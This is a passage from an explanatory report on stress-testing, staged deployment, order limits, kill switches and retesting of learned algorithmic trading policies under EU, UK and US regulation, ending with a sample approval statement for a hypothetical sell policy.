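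The firm must also validate its algorithms and controls every year, in a report that its risk managers write and senior management approves. As part of this validation, it tests its systems at twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. These load tests check nearly the opposite of the condition in the million-share example, where the market's volume halves.

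The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, also reads the annual requirement as a test of capacity. In its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA acknowledges that doubling trades is harder to test than doubling messages, and accepts a reasonable level of assurance. It also says that the rules still apply when a person approves each order, if an algorithm chose the price, timing or quantity.

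ESMA notes that neither RTS 6 nor its parent law, MiFID II, specifically addresses AI, so firms have the same duties for a learned policy as for any other algorithm. ESMA wants supervisors to check how firms take AI into account in the annual validation, and it expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. Firms should consider the risks of signals from reinforcement learning when they set order limits. The EU's AI Act does not currently list algorithmic trading as a high-risk use, but the list is subject to annual review.

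In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange, including those that give customers that access. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires them to establish, document and maintain controls that limit their financial exposure. According to *Market Access Rule*, a page by FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, firms test these controls periodically, and the chief executive certifies them each year based on those tests. A fund that trades through a broker will therefore mostly encounter the rule as limits its broker sets. The rule covers the controls around a policy, so the firm still has to judge how well the policy trades.

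UK expectations come closest to requiring a liquidity stress test. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA, 2018), which supervises banks and the largest investment firms, expects each relevant department to sign off on an algorithm's risks under both normal and "severe but plausible" conditions. Testers should not have developed the algorithm, and they should document material differences between the test and live environments. Firms should include algorithmic trading in their wider stress tests and, where appropriate, test it separately.

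| Text | Load on systems | Behavior when liquidity fails |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2017/589 | Yearly tests at twice the six-month peaks | Required before deployment, with no set scenarios |
| ESMA briefing | Explains the yearly tests | Advises firms to consider retesting after retraining |
| US Rule 15c3-5 | Covers the broker's risk controls | Limits exposure, without testing the policy's decisions |
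| PRA statement | Delay and capacity, in normal and severe conditions | Sign-off under severe conditions, with separate tests where appropriate |

The quality of behavior tests varies in practice. The Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator, examined ten firms that trade with their own money in its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). The firms' simulations used past market stress, invented scenarios, or both. At some firms, the simulations lacked sophistication or did not appear to consider a wide range of market scenarios.

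Firms need to check for amendments before relying on any of these texts. ESMA applied the testing articles of RTS 6 in their original form in its February 2026 briefing, which is good evidence that they were still in force in the EU. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU, and the UK government's copy carries a warning that it may not show changes made by the PRA and FCA. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* describes a proposal to revoke a related standard, RTS 8, which covers market-making agreements and so matters for a policy that would stop quoting in a shock. US brokers should use the current codified rule, because the SEC's release dates from 2010.

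### Staged release

Before firms deploy an algorithm, the EU regulation requires them to set limits on the number of instruments it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of venues it uses. The regulation's introductory text calls for cautious limits and closer monitoring, even if the algorithm has succeeded on another venue. The FCA found that firms released algorithms slowly and in phases, starting with small pilot trades.

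| Stage | What it can reveal | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Live data, no real orders | Wrong inputs, delays, how often the policy hits its limits | Real fills, place in the queue, impact |
| Small real orders | Fill probability, rejected orders, fees, price moves after a fill | Impact, unless there are very many orders |
| Rising limits | How cost grows with size | Costs in a shock, unless one occurs |

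Running without real orders is best for finding software errors. The firm records one day's live data, then feeds it to the test version of the policy, which should produce the same orders as the live version. If the orders differ, one version may be scaling its inputs differently or receiving data late. Any profit figure from this stage has the same weakness as one from a replay backtest, because nobody has traded against the policy's orders.

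Trading small orders lets the firm compare simulated fills with real ones. Suppose the simulator gave a 30% chance of a fill within a minute, but only 44 of the first 200 real orders (22%) filled in that time. That is about 2.5 standard errors below the prediction, so the simulator probably overstated the chance of a fill, and the stress test needs repeating. The firm should also record how the price moves after each fill to check whether the simulator understated adverse selection.

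Market impact is much harder to measure than fills. Suppose the policy accounts for a share $\phi$ of trading volume while its order executes. Under the square-root rule with a constant of 1, its average impact is $\sqrt{\phi}$ times the typical random price move over the same period. The number of orders needed to put the average impact two standard errors above zero is therefore

$$n=\frac{4}{\phi}$$

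Detecting market impact takes 40 orders at 10% of volume, but 400 at 1%. If a pilot of 50 small orders shows no impact, the result is almost no evidence that impact is absent.

As the limits rise, the firm can check how impact cost grows with order size. Doubling the order should make the total impact cost 2.8 times as large. If the cost quadruples, the next increase will cost more than planned, and the firm should stop raising the limits until it knows why. The plan should require a set number of orders at each stage rather than a profit target, since a policy can easily make money for a month by luck.

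The stress test caps the size at 300,000 shares in all of these stages, so low trading costs in a calm month don't justify exceeding that limit.

### Limits and stop functions

Controls outside the policy should work even when the policy does something nobody expected. The EU regulation requires price collars, which block orders priced too far from set levels, and limits on order size, order value and the number of messages. It also requires a throttle that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated person turns it back on. The firm must adjust its market-risk limits as liquidity changes. A limit of 300,000 shares is far too loose if the book has lost 90% of its depth.

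ESMA separates hard blocks, which traders cannot override, from soft blocks, which warn them at a lower threshold. It also expects firms to limit both the whole order and each piece an algorithm splits it into. If a policy sells 300,000 shares in pieces of 1,000, a cap of 2,000 per piece would not stop a faulty loop that kept selling after the order was complete, but a cumulative limit of 300,000 would.

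Position limits also have to count unfilled orders. Suppose a market maker may hold 100,000 shares, already holds 90,000, and has ten open orders to buy 5,000 each. A control that counts only completed trades would show the position 10,000 shares under the limit, but in a sell-off all ten orders could fill within seconds and take the position to 140,000.

Testing the controls takes four kinds of run:

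1. Run every stress scenario with the controls on and off, and record what they blocked and when.
2. Replace the policy with a deliberately faulty program that sends the largest permitted order as often as it can. Its position should never pass the limit.
3. Freeze the market data, then cut the connection to the exchange, and check that trading stops.
4. Use the stop function during a load test, and time how long it takes to cancel the last order.

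The position limit should allow for the stop function's delay in the last test. If a policy sends 20 orders a second for 500 shares each and the stop function takes three seconds, another 30,000 shares could trade after someone presses the button. The limit should then be at least 30,000 shares below the largest position the firm can accept. The PRA expects firms to check the stop function's speed periodically.

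The EU regulation requires a stop function, or kill switch, only to cancel orders. The firm still holds its positions afterward, and a seller still has shares to sell. The regulation separately requires arrangements for managing the remaining positions and for shutting an algorithm down without causing disorder.

An automatic rule that sells everything at once can turn a limited loss into a much larger one. Suppose a policy holds 200,000 shares at \$50 when it reaches its loss limit, in a market with 4% volatility and volume of five million shares a day. The remaining bids total 200,000 shares, spread evenly from the current price to 6% below it. Selling immediately would fill all of these bids at an average loss of 3%, or \$300,000. Selling at a tenth of market volume would take 156 minutes and cost about \$80,000 in price impact.

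The slower exit is riskier because the price may keep falling for other reasons. If the price falls at a steady rate, the slower exit still costs less unless the drop exceeds 4.4% over those 156 minutes. Sometimes the drop will be larger, so the stress test needs to include the exit rule. The rule should cap the number of shares sold per minute at a fixed level, because a target based on current volume let the sell program of May 2010 speed up during the crash. In the simulated crowd described earlier, a trading ban helped, while forced selling made the crash far worse.

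It is usually safer to use separate commands to stop trading and to reduce the position. The first blocks new orders and cancels open ones. The second reduces the position at a tested speed, and a person can delay it. A market maker may also need permission to place orders that reduce its inventory, since a complete ban on new orders would prevent it from exiting its position.

### When the market leaves the tested range

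A stress result applies only to conditions like those in the test. The firm should compare live conditions with the tested range throughout the day, and watch for these signals:

- The spread, the recovery speed or the depth of the whole book is worse than in any scenario.
- Each setting is within its range, but their combination is farther from normal than any tested combination.
- Fills become one-sided. If buy orders normally fill 30% of the time and 26 of the last 50 filled, the rate is about 3.4 standard errors too high.
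- Trading costs stay above the forecast for orders of that size.
- The policy receives inputs far outside their training range.
- The controls block many more orders than they did in the test.

These signals mean that the firm no longer has evidence about how the policy will behave. That is a good reason to cut the policy's order sizes or stop it from opening new positions, even without proof that it is failing. These responses need to be automatic. EU firms must generate real-time alerts within five seconds, but the E-mini fell 5% in under five minutes in 2010, and reading the alert, finding a colleague and agreeing on a response could take most of that time.

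A retrained policy should pass the full stress test, including a new search for its own worst case, before it trades. ESMA says it would be good practice to consider retesting after changes such as retraining, and it warns in its briefing that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. The PRA similarly does not expect firms to split a significant change into smaller ones that get less rigorous tests.

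If a firm compares each version only with the previous one, small increases in the stressed loss can add up without triggering a full test. Suppose each monthly update adds 3 basis points to the stressed loss, and the firm repeats the full test only when an update adds more than 5. After a year, the loss has grown by 36 basis points with no new full test. Quick checks between full tests should therefore compare the new version with the last one that passed the full test. A policy that keeps learning while it trades has no fixed version to test, so the firm should freeze it and release updates on a schedule.

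A firm should also retest after a new shock, and before it raises the size limit, enters a new market, or changes the policy's data, delays or controls. The FCA praised firms that quickly added new periods of market stress to their test data.

### A model statement of the result

Whoever approves a policy needs to know what the firm tested. The following statement covers a hypothetical seller at the size chosen above, and its test details are invented. Its exclusions are serious because they include a crash like that of May 2010, and an approver could reasonably refuse to sign until the firm has tested that case in a reactive simulator.

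| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Policy | Seller, version 4.2, frozen with its input scaling on 1 September 2026. It always takes its preferred action. |
| Approved use | Selling one named stock over a full trading day, up to 300,000 shares across all accounts. |
| Normal market | Price of \$50, volume of ten million shares a day, daily volatility of 2%. |
| Scenario | Volume halves, volatility doubles, and other traders' selling lowers the price by 3% over the day. 3,000 runs. |
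| Market model | Square-root impact with a constant of 1. Other traders do not react to the policy. |
| Result | Average loss of \$372,000, with a 95% margin of error of \$12,000, against a limit of \$400,000. The worst 10% of runs lost an average of \$980,000, for which the firm set no limit. Every run completed the order. |
| Baseline | TWAP lost an average of \$381,000 on the same random draws. The difference is within sampling error. |
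| Controls during the test | Maximum of 300,000 shares in total and 2,000 a minute. The stop function cancels orders and leaves the position unchanged. |
| Exclusions | Trading halts, late data, an emptying order book, similar policies selling at the same time, volatility above 4%, and volume below five million shares. |
| Differences from live trading | The test filled every order in full and charged no exchange fees. |
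| Retest | After any retraining, change of size, market, data or controls, or new market shock, and in any case by 1 September 2027. |
| Responsibility | Names of the policy's owner, the independent tester, and the person who authorized deployment. |
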